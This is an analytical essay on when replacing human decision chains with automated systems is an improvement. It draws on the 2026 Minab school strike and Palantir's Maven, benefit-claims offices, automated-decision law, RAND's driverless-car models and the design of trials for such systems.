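On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, put the toll at 156 or more, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults.

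By 2017, new walls and entrances separated the school from the Revolutionary Guard naval base that its site had once been part of. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Each entry in that database has an agency responsible for updating it, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). But a person familiar with the process could say only that this entry was probably the job of either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, officers should check it against recent imagery, according to The New York Times (2026). The agency had long given Iran's navy a lower priority than Iran's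 missiles, China or North Korea.

One analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Zee News reports that analysts reviewed the building again in later years but that nobody corrected the entry.

CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development software also had automatic alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, and that commanders set the alerts aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Some of the intelligence was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and hadn't reached many of the fixed ones. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders acted for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

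Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had expanded its teams of these specialists after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021. They map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the teams by about 90%, and Central Command's shrank from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. It isn't clear that a review would have raised doubts about the site.

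Planners also had less time. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each would serve the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes with Palantir's Maven. The officials were describing this preparation, not the legal review or the commander's approval. Separately, the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets.

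The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it isn't clear why. Their expectation is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders had ignored such alerts. CNN's sources didn't identify the software that showed the alerts as Maven, so it may have been a different system, or the alerts may have reached different people. The Pentagon's unpublished findings may explain the discrepancy.

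### Whether people or the machine failed

In early reporting in March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake in wartime. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further and argued that AI would probably have avoided it. Software can compare old and new satellite images, and even an internet search might have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

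By September, officials close to the inquiry were describing a series of preventable failures that included relying too much on AI. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect more from them than the contract promises.

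These accounts are more compatible than they look. Nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned. It received an entry that described a school as a military site and processed it like any other. Machine error is therefore a poor explanation, and a more accurate target-recognition model might have changed nothing. But the software still mattered, because it made the work faster and some staff relied on it for a check that it didn't perform.

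The human chain wasn't sound either. The entry had been wrong for years before the war, an analyst's warning had gone to the wrong place, and commanders had bypassed the alerts. By doctrine, analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all examine a target. But if they all rely on the same entry, they will almost always make the same errors, and five checks will catch little more than one would. The Free Press Journal reported that investigators found the people involved were highly confident the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility. Their confidence is weak evidence if it came mostly from that same entry.

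A slower chain made a similar mistake in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and believed the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. Tenet told Congress that the officers choosing the target had no procedure to follow and that database shortcomings had hidden the error (*CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, 1999). One mid-level CIA officer repeatedly questioned the target, but nobody acted on his concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). A human chain may have no reliable way to stop even when someone in it notices a mistake.

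Albergotti's argument supports adding an automatic check for stale records. Palantir has since built one, and it has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. But nobody has published how many outdated entries it misses or how many false alarms it raises. If there are too many false alarms, commanders in a hurry may ignore it as they ignored the earlier alerts.

### Finding the functions before replacing anyone

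An office can start by tracing cases that its chain stopped or changed, such as files a supervisor sent back, payments someone cancelled at the last minute, and refusals a caseworker reversed after a phone call. For each one, the office should find out who noticed the problem, what they saw, and whether the machine would have had the same information. If a caseworker caught a false address because she walks past the building every day, the machine won't catch it.

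A sample of cases will usually miss functions that people rarely perform. If somebody prevents a disaster once in every 5,000 cases, a random sample of 200 has only about a 4% chance of including one, so the office also has to look through incident reports and ask people what they remember.

Interviews work best when they are about particular events, because general questions such as "What does your job involve?" tend to produce the job description. An interviewer learns more by asking a caseworker when she last ignored the manual, whom she rings when a file looks odd, and what would go wrong if she followed the written procedure exactly. Unions sometimes protest with a work-to-rule, in which staff do only what the rules require, and the organisation slows down because so much of the work was never in the rules.

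Staff who fear for their jobs may exaggerate what they do, so the office should check their accounts against real cases. It should also talk to appeal judges and charities that advise claimants, because they see mistakes that staff don't. Some functions won't be worth keeping. For example, a second supervisor's signature probably doesn't protect anyone if she has signed every file for ten years and never changed one.

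Each function worth keeping then needs an owner, a person or system that performs it after the change. The claims office might assign its functions like this.

| Function | Owner in the new system | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting missing facts | A clerk who rings everyone whose file is incomplete | Remove a payslip from 50 test files and see how many calls the clerk makes |
| Noticing stale records | A data officer who re-checks old entries | Plant 50 outdated entries and count how many get through |
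| Giving reasons | The machine, in letters that name the rule and the document | Ask claimants what they would send to challenge the refusal |
| Hearing objections | Appeal staff with the power to reverse the machine | Count the wrongful refusals that remain after appeal |
| Refusing improper orders | A lawyer who can suspend the system | Propose an unlawful rule in an exercise |
| Answering for results | A senior manager who receives the error figures | Ask her for last month's error rate |
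| Training successors | A supervisor who reserves some easy claims for trainees | Have trainees decide hard claims without help |

The tests matter because a named owner may not do the job. An agency was already responsible for the Minab school's entry. An owner needs enough time, access to the information and the authority to stop a decision. The office should check for all three by planting mistakes.

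The supplier should also list in writing the checks that its system doesn't perform, and the system's users should read that list. If Central Command's staff had known that Maven wouldn't check for stale intelligence, some of them might have checked for it themselves.

### Whether some decisions need a human anyway

Many people think some decisions require a human, even if a machine would make them more accurately and the office could reassign everything else the human chain did.

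One argument is that an official who takes away someone's income owes that person a justification they can understand and dispute, and "the model gave you a score of 0.43" isn't one. Another, about dignity, is that someone facing eviction may want a decision from a person who understands what losing a home is like and could make an exception. Even if an automated decision is correct, it may treat her only as a row of data.

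A human chain also provides someone to answer for the result. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death. He thought a fully autonomous weapon would leave no such person, because the programmer couldn't foresee its decision, the commander couldn't control it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless.

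In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand for individual treatment, and the wider effects on society. He finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. On individual treatment, he notes that human officials also generalise from one person to another. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

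Huq's doubts are stronger because existing human chains often provide none of these goods. A caseworker can refuse a claim with a form letter, never speak to the claimant and have no power to make exceptions. The aftermath of Minab shows that a human chain doesn't even guarantee that anyone will take responsibility. Lawmakers say an independent officer submitted an initial report in April. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The United States hadn't publicly accepted responsibility or announced compensation for the families.

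Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the information from its interviews, according to Cohen's sources. Commanders who were still ordering strikes might have used that information to avoid another mistake.

Human responsibility can work better than this. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, delivered eleven weeks after the bombing, Tenet (1999) accepted "ultimate responsibility" for the role of intelligence in it and said his agency wouldn't blame time pressure. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded others, and the United States paid compensation.

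So having people in the chain doesn't guarantee reasons, a hearing or accountability, but people are still necessary. A machine can give specific reasons, sometimes better ones than a hurried clerk, but it can't resign, pay compensation or go to prison. So a person has to be answerable for the decisions, though that person needn't decide every case. A manager can fairly answer for 10,000 automated decisions if she knows the error rates and can switch the system off.

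The case for a human decision is strongest when there is no set answer to check it against. A benefit claim usually has a correct answer under the rules, but whether a judge should show mercy, or how many civilian deaths a military objective could justify, is a moral judgement. It is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be more accurate at those. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that experts say people should never hand over the weighing of civilian deaths to a machine.

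For ordinary claims, a right to human review on request gives people much of what they want from a human decision. Suppose the machine decides all 10,000 claims, and 1,000 of the people it refuses ask for a caseworker. Half of those 1,000 are eligible. If the caseworker's mistakes are independent of the machine's, she corrects 450 wrongful refusals and adds 100 wrongful approvals. The office then makes 650 errors and spends about $80,000, compared with 800 errors and $744,000 in the review-of-refusals chain.

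Review on request reduces errors as long as more than about 18% of those asking are eligible, which is likely when 30% of all refused claimants are eligible. But people who are ill, frightened or unable to read the letter may not ask, so the office should also review some refusals without a request. If the caseworker tends to make the same mistakes as the machine, or defers to it, she will correct fewer than 450 errors.

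### What the law requires

European law comes closest to granting a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

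The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 22 broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid the article by having a clerk routinely approve the result. In 2025, the court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

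In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The existing wording applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

Britain has already loosened its version. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction with a permission to automate significant decisions, provided the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, challenge it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A British claims office could therefore automate an ordinary income test fairly freely, but it would need explicit consent or a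 specific legal basis to automate a disability assessment.

People in the United States have no general right to a human decision. The Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. This protection applies when an agency wants to stop someone's benefits, but not when a private employer rejects an applicant.

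In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that judges should decide which procedures are due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost. The Court ruled that the government could stop a man's disability benefits without a hearing beforehand, partly because medical records were usually reliable evidence and he could have a hearing later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

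The *Mathews* test resembles the earlier calculation of what an error costs. Human review on request would cost the claims office $60,000 and prevent a net 350 errors, or about $171 each. A court would struggle to call that too expensive if a wrongful refusal can cost someone a month's rent. But judges don't simply apply a formula. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted, and the Court said that bare statistics rarely settle whether a process is fair.

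An automated system can fail this test if no one can check it. In 2017, a federal judge let Houston's teachers go to trial over secret software that scored their performance, because they had no way to verify scores that could get them fired. The school district settled. The judge objected to the secrecy, and the same objection would apply to a human evaluator who refused to explain how he reached his scores.

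The laws of war require attacking forces to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out. This duty applies whatever tools they use. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, but the White House rejected the finding. The mission's report isn't binding, according to the Hindustan Times.

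Lyngaas reports that American law doesn't explicitly limit where in the targeting process the military can use AI. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The Pentagon says the human operator and the chain of command are responsible. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI that processed it. If commanders did dismiss warnings that the intelligence was years out of date, it will be hard to argue that relying on it was reasonable.

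## Testing the argument that an imperfect system is still an improvement

Supporters of automation often argue that a machine needn't be perfect, because the people it would replace make mistakes too. This is true, but it doesn't show that the machine is an improvement. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs these premises:

1. The existing chain makes errors at a known rate.
2. The machine makes fewer errors on the same cases.
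3. The machine's errors are no worse in kind, and don't fall on people who are less able to bear them.
4. Faster or cheaper decisions won't lead the organisation to make many more harmful ones.
5. The organisation keeps whatever else the chain was doing, or those functions weren't worth their cost.
6. No better alternative is available.

Therefore, replacing the chain with the machine is an improvement.

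The claim about alternatives belongs in the argument because an organisation deciding what to buy needs to know whether another option would be better than the machine. Strictly, the machine could be better than the existing chain even if such an option existed.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The chain's error rate is known | The office tested one caseworker, although several people handle each case |
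| The machine errs less on the same cases | Its lead disappears when both sides decide ordinary incoming files |
| Its errors are no worse | Claimants overturn far fewer of them on appeal, or one group's error rate rises while the total falls |
| Use won't grow harmfully | Managers plan ten times as many investigations, and the error rate won't fall to match |
| The chain's other functions survive | The old chain catches a planted mistake that the new one lets through |
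| No better alternative is available | A reform that the office could afford would prevent more errors |

Refuting a premise defeats the argument, but the conclusion may still be true. If a machine's errors are somewhat worse than people's but a tenth as common, it may well do less harm overall. The evaluator then has to weigh the harms directly. More often, I suspect, nobody has tested the premise, so the conclusion is unproven.

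The premises must also all be true of the same system. A supplier might show that its machine is accurate on complete files, that claimants can phone a person, and that the office will save $580,000 a year. But the office saves that much only if it gets rid of the people who fill in missing information in the files and answer the phone.

### Comparing real options

In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticised other economists who found that a real market fell short of a theoretical ideal and concluded that the government should intervene, without asking whether a real government would do better. He called this the nirvana approach and argued for comparing "alternative real institutional arrangements" instead. He still accepted using an ideal as a standard, as long as economists judged every option against it.

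Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies. One is to assume that the alternative is better, so that any flaw in the present arrangement becomes a reason to switch. Another is to ignore what the alternative costs. The third is to rely on plans that would work only if people behaved differently.

Both sides make these mistakes about automation. A critic who rejects the claims office's machine because it gets 10% of claims wrong, when a caseworker gets 12% wrong, is comparing it with an ideal. So is a supplier who compares real caseworkers with a machine tested only on tidy files. *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (Conversable Economist, 2021) points out that real policies differ from the ones in economic models because self-interested legislators and regulators carry them out. Installed software differs from the demonstration for similar reasons. A manager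 whose plan requires a supervisor to read 10,000 proposals a year without a lapse in attention is assuming that people could be different from how they are.

The converse mistake is to compare the machine only with the chain as it stands. This leaves out every other real option, though it seems to follow Demsetz's advice because both options compared are real. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz himself of something similar, arguing that he claimed to compare institutions in his earlier work on property rights but analysed only one. Other options are especially easy to leave out when a salesman is promoting the machine and nobody is paid to promote a better form or a second reader. The office may then decide without considering them.

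### What the same money would do

A practical test is to ask what the organisation would get if it spent the money on a more ordinary improvement. The claims office now has one caseworker read each claim, which costs $600,000 and results in 1,200 errors each year. In the table, the figures for the checklist and the payroll link are invented for illustration, and the others follow from the office's earlier figures.

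| Change | Yearly cost compared with now | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A checklist of documents to ask for | +$20,000 | 120 |
| A link to employers' payroll records | +$100,000 | 300 |
| A second reader for every refusal | +$144,000 | 400 |
| The machine alone | −$580,000 | 200 |
| The machine, with a caseworker reviewing refusals on request | −$520,000 | 550 |

The payroll link and the second reader each prevent more errors than the machine alone, at a cost of only $333 and $360 per error prevented. An office that compared the machine only with its present chain would miss this.

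But the machine saves so much that the office could pay for any of these reforms out of the savings. The best option in the table uses the machine and keeps a caseworker for people who object, so the strongest alternative to replacing the whole chain may be replacing part of it. However, claimants benefit from the savings only if the office is allowed to spend some of the money on them. If the finance ministry takes all $580,000, claimants get the version that prevents 200 errors.

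Managers sometimes reply that the alternatives aren't available because they can get money for software but not for salaries. That may be true for the manager, but the government sets both budgets and could change them. An adviser to the government should therefore count the second reader as an available alternative, though an adviser to the manager may not be able to.

An office comparing an automated system with a cheap reform, such as a checklist, should measure how well both work rather than assume that everyone will follow the checklist. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist for operations. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted checklists.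 Perhaps some staff ticked the boxes without making the checks, or perhaps the original hospitals had more room to improve.

An organisation that installs a machine usually tidies its records first, and the machine may get credit for improvements that came from the better records. The Maven system puts many sources of data on one map and also runs AI models that recognise objects, and either could be done without the other. Before Maven existed, analysts sometimes had to consult printouts from unconnected terminals, according to CSIS, and a Pentagon official recalled people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Some of Maven's gains in speed must come from bringing the data together rather than from the AI models.

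Earlier experience suggests that the records alone can be very useful. In 2011, six years before he founded Project Maven, Cukor helped bring Palantir's data platform to US forces in Afghanistan. Kraus recounts that the platform combined records from different sources and showed that the forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that poor record-keeping about roadside bombs had infuriated Cukor. A shared database can help with that problem even without automated recognition.

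The claims office can separate the two effects by giving caseworkers the new records as well. Suppose their error rate falls from 12% to 9%, while the machine gets 10% wrong with the same records. The machine would still be cheaper, but less accurate than the caseworkers. The improvement the supplier promised would have come from the payroll link.

Driverless cars have similar alternatives. RAND's *The Road to Zero* includes automated vehicles in its plan for ending US road deaths, but also calls for enforcement, safer road layouts, lower speeds where crashes are likely and better trauma care. A country can do all of these and allow driverless cars too. An alternative therefore counts against a machine only if adopting the machine hinders the alternative, for example by using up the money or by giving politicians an excuse not to fix a dangerous junction.

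### When waiting costs lives

A better system may be coming, but people suffer in the meantime. According to Kraus, Maven played no part in the 2021 drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have been alive if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. That is true only if the software would have detected something the people watching missed and the commanders would have believed it, and nobody has shown that either would have happened.

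The most careful version of the argument concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without them. The user has to supply the assumptions:

- how much people will drive, and how much extra travel driverless cars will cause
- how safe ordinary cars will become
- when driverless cars will go on sale, and how quickly they will spread
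- how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones

The model doesn't predict any of these. It works out what follows from them.

Kalra and Groves tested this argument for self-driving cars across 500 possible futures. They compared a rule that allows the cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with rules that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the short term, the 10% rule saved more lives in nearly all the futures. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths, according to their full report, *The Enemy of Good*.

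RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of these futures for the United States.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when first sold | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cover 80% of miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

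A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. If driverless cars cover a share *s* of all miles and are a fraction *k* safer than people, they prevent a share *s* × *k* of the year's deaths. Suppose annual deaths would otherwise stay constant, and *s* and *k* rise in straight lines between the values in the table. By 2070, early release prevents about 21 years' worth of deaths and waiting prevents about 10.8, a ratio of 1.9, which is similar to the ratio in RAND's own results.

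Only about 1.4 of those 21 years' worth come before 2035. Self-driving cars save few lives while they are only slightly safer than human drivers. Even if they covered 80% of miles, cars that stayed 10% safer would prevent just 8% of deaths. Almost all the benefit of early release comes from having many of the cars on the road by the time they are much safer.

So it matters whether the cars improve because people use them. RAND assumed that they do, because driving more miles in more conditions gives the software more to learn from. Suppose instead that testing and simulation alone made the cars nearly perfect by 2035, and they went on sale then. If they took 30 years to reach 80% of miles, they would prevent 14.4 years' worth of deaths, well short of the 21 from early release. If people trusted them more and switched in 15 years, they would prevent 19.8, nearly as many as early release. The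 argument for early release therefore depends on how quickly drivers switch as well as on how the cars learn.

Maven has improved both in exercises and in real use. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it in 90-day cycles tied to regular exercises. Probasco reports that when soldiers noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. But according to Bateman and Manson, this hadn't prepared Maven for the war in Ukraine, where it performed poorly with snow and tanks until staff collected new images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Retraining the algorithms required images from a real war, but not giving them authority to make decisions. If a system can learn from real cases while people make the decisions, the need to learn is a weak reason to put it in charge.

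Early failures could also delay adoption. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash might halt the industry, and she thought the right standard was probably between slightly safer and nearly perfect. The full report also suggests that a middle ground may save the most lives, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). People who cite the model as an argument against waiting can easily omit this qualification.

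Suppose the backlash kept the cars off the roads until 2050, after which they spread as quickly as in RAND's waiting scenario. By the same rough calculation, they would prevent only 4.8 years' worth of deaths by 2070, less than half as many as waiting until 2040 would. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash was above about 63%.

The cars might also create dangers that the safety figure leaves out. Planetizen's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality* suggests that pedestrians may become less cautious, and that people will travel more once travelling is easier. If every car were 10% safer but total travel rose by just over 11%, the extra travel would cancel the gain. RAND's model can include extra travel, but only if the user adds it.

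Events since 2017 have matched neither scenario. Nobody began selling Americans a car in 2020 that could drive itself everywhere without supervision. Waymo ran taxis instead, and by June 2026 they had driven less than 0.01% as far without a human driver as Americans drive in a year. Yet they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. RAND's early-release scenario reached a similar level of safety in the 2030s, after years of sales to the public. Waymo's figures cover only some cities, but they suggest that developers can learn from a small professional fleet much of what RAND expected to require a mass market.

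The backlash was narrower than Kalra feared. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxis the following year. Waymo kept expanding in the same city, perhaps because regulators could tell the companies apart.

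*Tackling the Road Safety Crisis* (National Academies, 2024) reports that US road deaths rose from about 37,000 in 2016 to 42,785 in 2022, then fell to an estimated 40,990 in 2023. Some of those people might have lived if safe driverless cars had been common. But no federal rule requiring near perfection was keeping the cars off the market. The main obstacle seems to have been the difficulty and expense of building them. The argument that people die while regulators wait works only if a machine that could save them is ready, so relaxing a standard that no machine can yet meet may save nobody.

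For an ordinary office, whether to buy now or wait often depends on the contract. Suppose the claims office expects a machine with a 6% error rate to be available in two years. If it waits, it will make 7,200 errors over the next ten years. If it buys today's machine and switches when the better one arrives, it will make 6,800. But if today's supplier insists on a ten-year contract, buying now will lead to 10,000 errors, and waiting would be better.

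### A machine that is less accurate than people

Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team told Manson "the machine can't be worse than a human". In early tests, the machine was worse at identifying tanks. Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and 30% in snow.

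Those figures are out of date, and the software is probably much better now. CSIS reports dramatic improvement since 2024 but gives no accuracy figure. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Maven now matches a human analyst.

Even the older figures are hard to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week into its combat trials, while Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true. If footage shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and shadows, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its marks are wrong. Manson told Hendrix that the first algorithms picked up everything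 and that their marks flickered on and off, because they judged each frame of video separately.

Still, a machine that finds only 60% of vehicles can be very useful if nobody would otherwise look. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to CSIS. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through the images the company collects in one day.

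Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in a week's footage, and analysts have time to watch a fifth of it.

| Who watches | Vehicles found |
|---|---|
| Analysts watch a fifth, and nobody watches the rest | 168 |
| The machine watches everything | 600 |
| Analysts watch a fifth, and the machine watches the rest | 648 |
| Enough analysts to watch everything | 840 |

The machine is less accurate than the analysts but finds far more vehicles, because it processes all the footage. It would find more whenever the analysts had time to watch less than about 71% of the footage (60/84), or about 36% in snow (30/84). But on the fifth that the analysts already watch, the machine would find 48 fewer vehicles than they do, so it is an improvement only on the footage they don't watch.

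These counts leave out false alarms. If half of the machine's marks are wrong, the 480 vehicles it finds in the unwatched footage come with 480 mistakes, and somebody has to check all 960 marks. Checking a marked image is much quicker than watching hours of film, so the system is probably still worthwhile. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that computer vision helped analysts go through 40% more imagery in a year. This is evidence of wider coverage, but it doesn't show how much the analysts missed.

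Maven replaces people as well as filling gaps. Manson told Hendrix that its developers counted six points in the decision cycle that involved a person. With Maven, computers replaced people at three of them and left a person only supervising at another. To be an improvement at those points, Maven has to do better than the person whose work it took over.

The baseline can also change after the purchase. An army might buy the software for footage that nobody watches, then hire fewer analysts because it has the software. A few years later, it could truthfully say that nobody would be watching the footage without the software. An evaluator should ask how many analysts there would have been if the army had never bought it.

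Making no decision at all can be a terrible baseline or a good one, depending on the case. During a raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed, which could have saved the soldiers' lives. But in Shabibi's account of the Baghdadi raid, Maven spotted a vehicle, and if the men in it were farm labourers, it would have been better if nobody had looked. When a machine adds strikes to a baseline of none, the wrongful strikes can be justified only if the correct ones do enough good to outweigh them. Evidence that people make more mistakes is not enough.

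A benefits backlog is a simpler case. Suppose 1,000 claims, 800 of them eligible, will sit unread for a year because the claims office is short of staff. A crude automated system that approves 80% of eligible claims and 20% of ineligible ones would pay 640 eligible people and wrongly pay 40 others. A caseworker would pay 720 eligible people and also wrongly pay 40. The system would therefore be a poor replacement for a caseworker but much better than leaving the claims unread.

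The other 160 eligible people lose a lot if the machine sends them a refusal letter and closes the file, but nothing if it leaves them in the queue for a caseworker. The office can therefore get most of the benefit of a weak machine by letting it approve claims but never refuse them.

An army could do the reverse and use a weak model to rule targets out but never to approve them. A model that recognised only 60% of schools would still protect some that every human reviewer had missed, but only if planners kept making their own checks and didn't treat the lack of a warning as proof that a building was safe to strike. Because of false alarms, planners would also have to take a second look at some genuine targets.

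## Trying out the replacement and monitoring it afterwards

After comparing its options on paper, an office still has to find out how the machine performs on the office's own cases. It can do this in five stages, each of which exposes more people to the machine's mistakes but also reveals problems that the previous stage couldn't.

### From old files to full use

The easiest stage is a test on past cases. The claims office can run thousands of archived files through the machine in a day and compare its decisions with a review panel's, and nobody is harmed if the machine fails. But archived files are tidier than new ones, and fields like lending and bail also have the selective-labels problem, where outcomes are known only for people who were given loans or released.

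The next step is shadow running, in which the machine decides real claims as they arrive but only the caseworkers' decisions take effect. The caseworkers don't see the machine's decisions. This tests how the machine handles incomplete files, this year's mix of claims and a payroll database that sometimes goes offline. Claimants never receive the machine's letters, so shadow running can't show how they would react to it.

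In a randomised trial, the office assigns each claim at random to the old chain or the new one, and both chains' decisions take effect. The office can then find out whether claimants understand the machine's letters well enough to appeal, and whether caseworkers who review its proposals start accepting them unread. Randomising claim by claim can miss effects on the whole office, though, because if a faster service attracts more applicants, they will turn up in both groups. An agency with twenty branches can avoid this problem by switching them over in random order, a few each month, and comparing the branches that have switched with those that haven't.

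After a successful trial, the office can use the machine for one region or one type of claim. This limited release lasts longer than a trial, so people who want to cheat have time to learn what the machine accepts, and staff stop behaving as if researchers were watching. Full use adds many more cases over several years. The office needs regular audits during this period to catch the rarest errors and slow changes, such as a new kind of employment that the machine handles badly, because these may not appear earlier.

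### How many cases a test needs

Chance can make a worse machine look better. Researchers usually plan a trial so that it has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference of the expected size. To compare error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on those terms, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

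cases. Telling the caseworker's 12% from the machine's 10% takes about 3,840 claims in each group, or nine months of the office's intake. Telling 11% from 10% takes about 14,750 in each, which is nearly three years' claims.

A panel also has to re-decide all those claims to find out which decisions were wrong. If the panel is wrong 5% of the time, the two error rates look closer together than they are, and each group needs about 6,140 claims instead of 3,840.

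Comparing accuracy takes much less work with shadow running, because the caseworker and the machine decide the same claims. If their mistakes are independent, about 3,850 claims are enough, and the panel needs to re-decide only the 750 or so on which the caseworker and the machine disagree. If the machine also makes half of the caseworker's mistakes, about 1,960 claims are enough, and the panel re-decides fewer than 200. The office can therefore settle most questions about accuracy before the trial and use the trial to study how people behave.

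Measuring how often rare, serious errors happen takes far more data. To be 95% confident that an error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, the office has to see about 30,000 cases without one, which would take three years. If one such error occurs, the office needs about 47,000 cases. No trial the office could realistically run will rule out these errors, so it has to limit the damage they can do. For example, it could have a caseworker confirm any decision that would stop someone's only income.

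### What Sweden's breast-screening trial showed

Some automated systems only have to be no worse than the decision chain they replace. Such a system passes a non-inferiority trial only if the confidence interval rules out a loss in performance larger than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. A narrower margin requires more cases. If the system and a caseworker both err on 12% of claims, showing that the system's error rate is at most one percentage point higher takes about 16,600 claims in each group.

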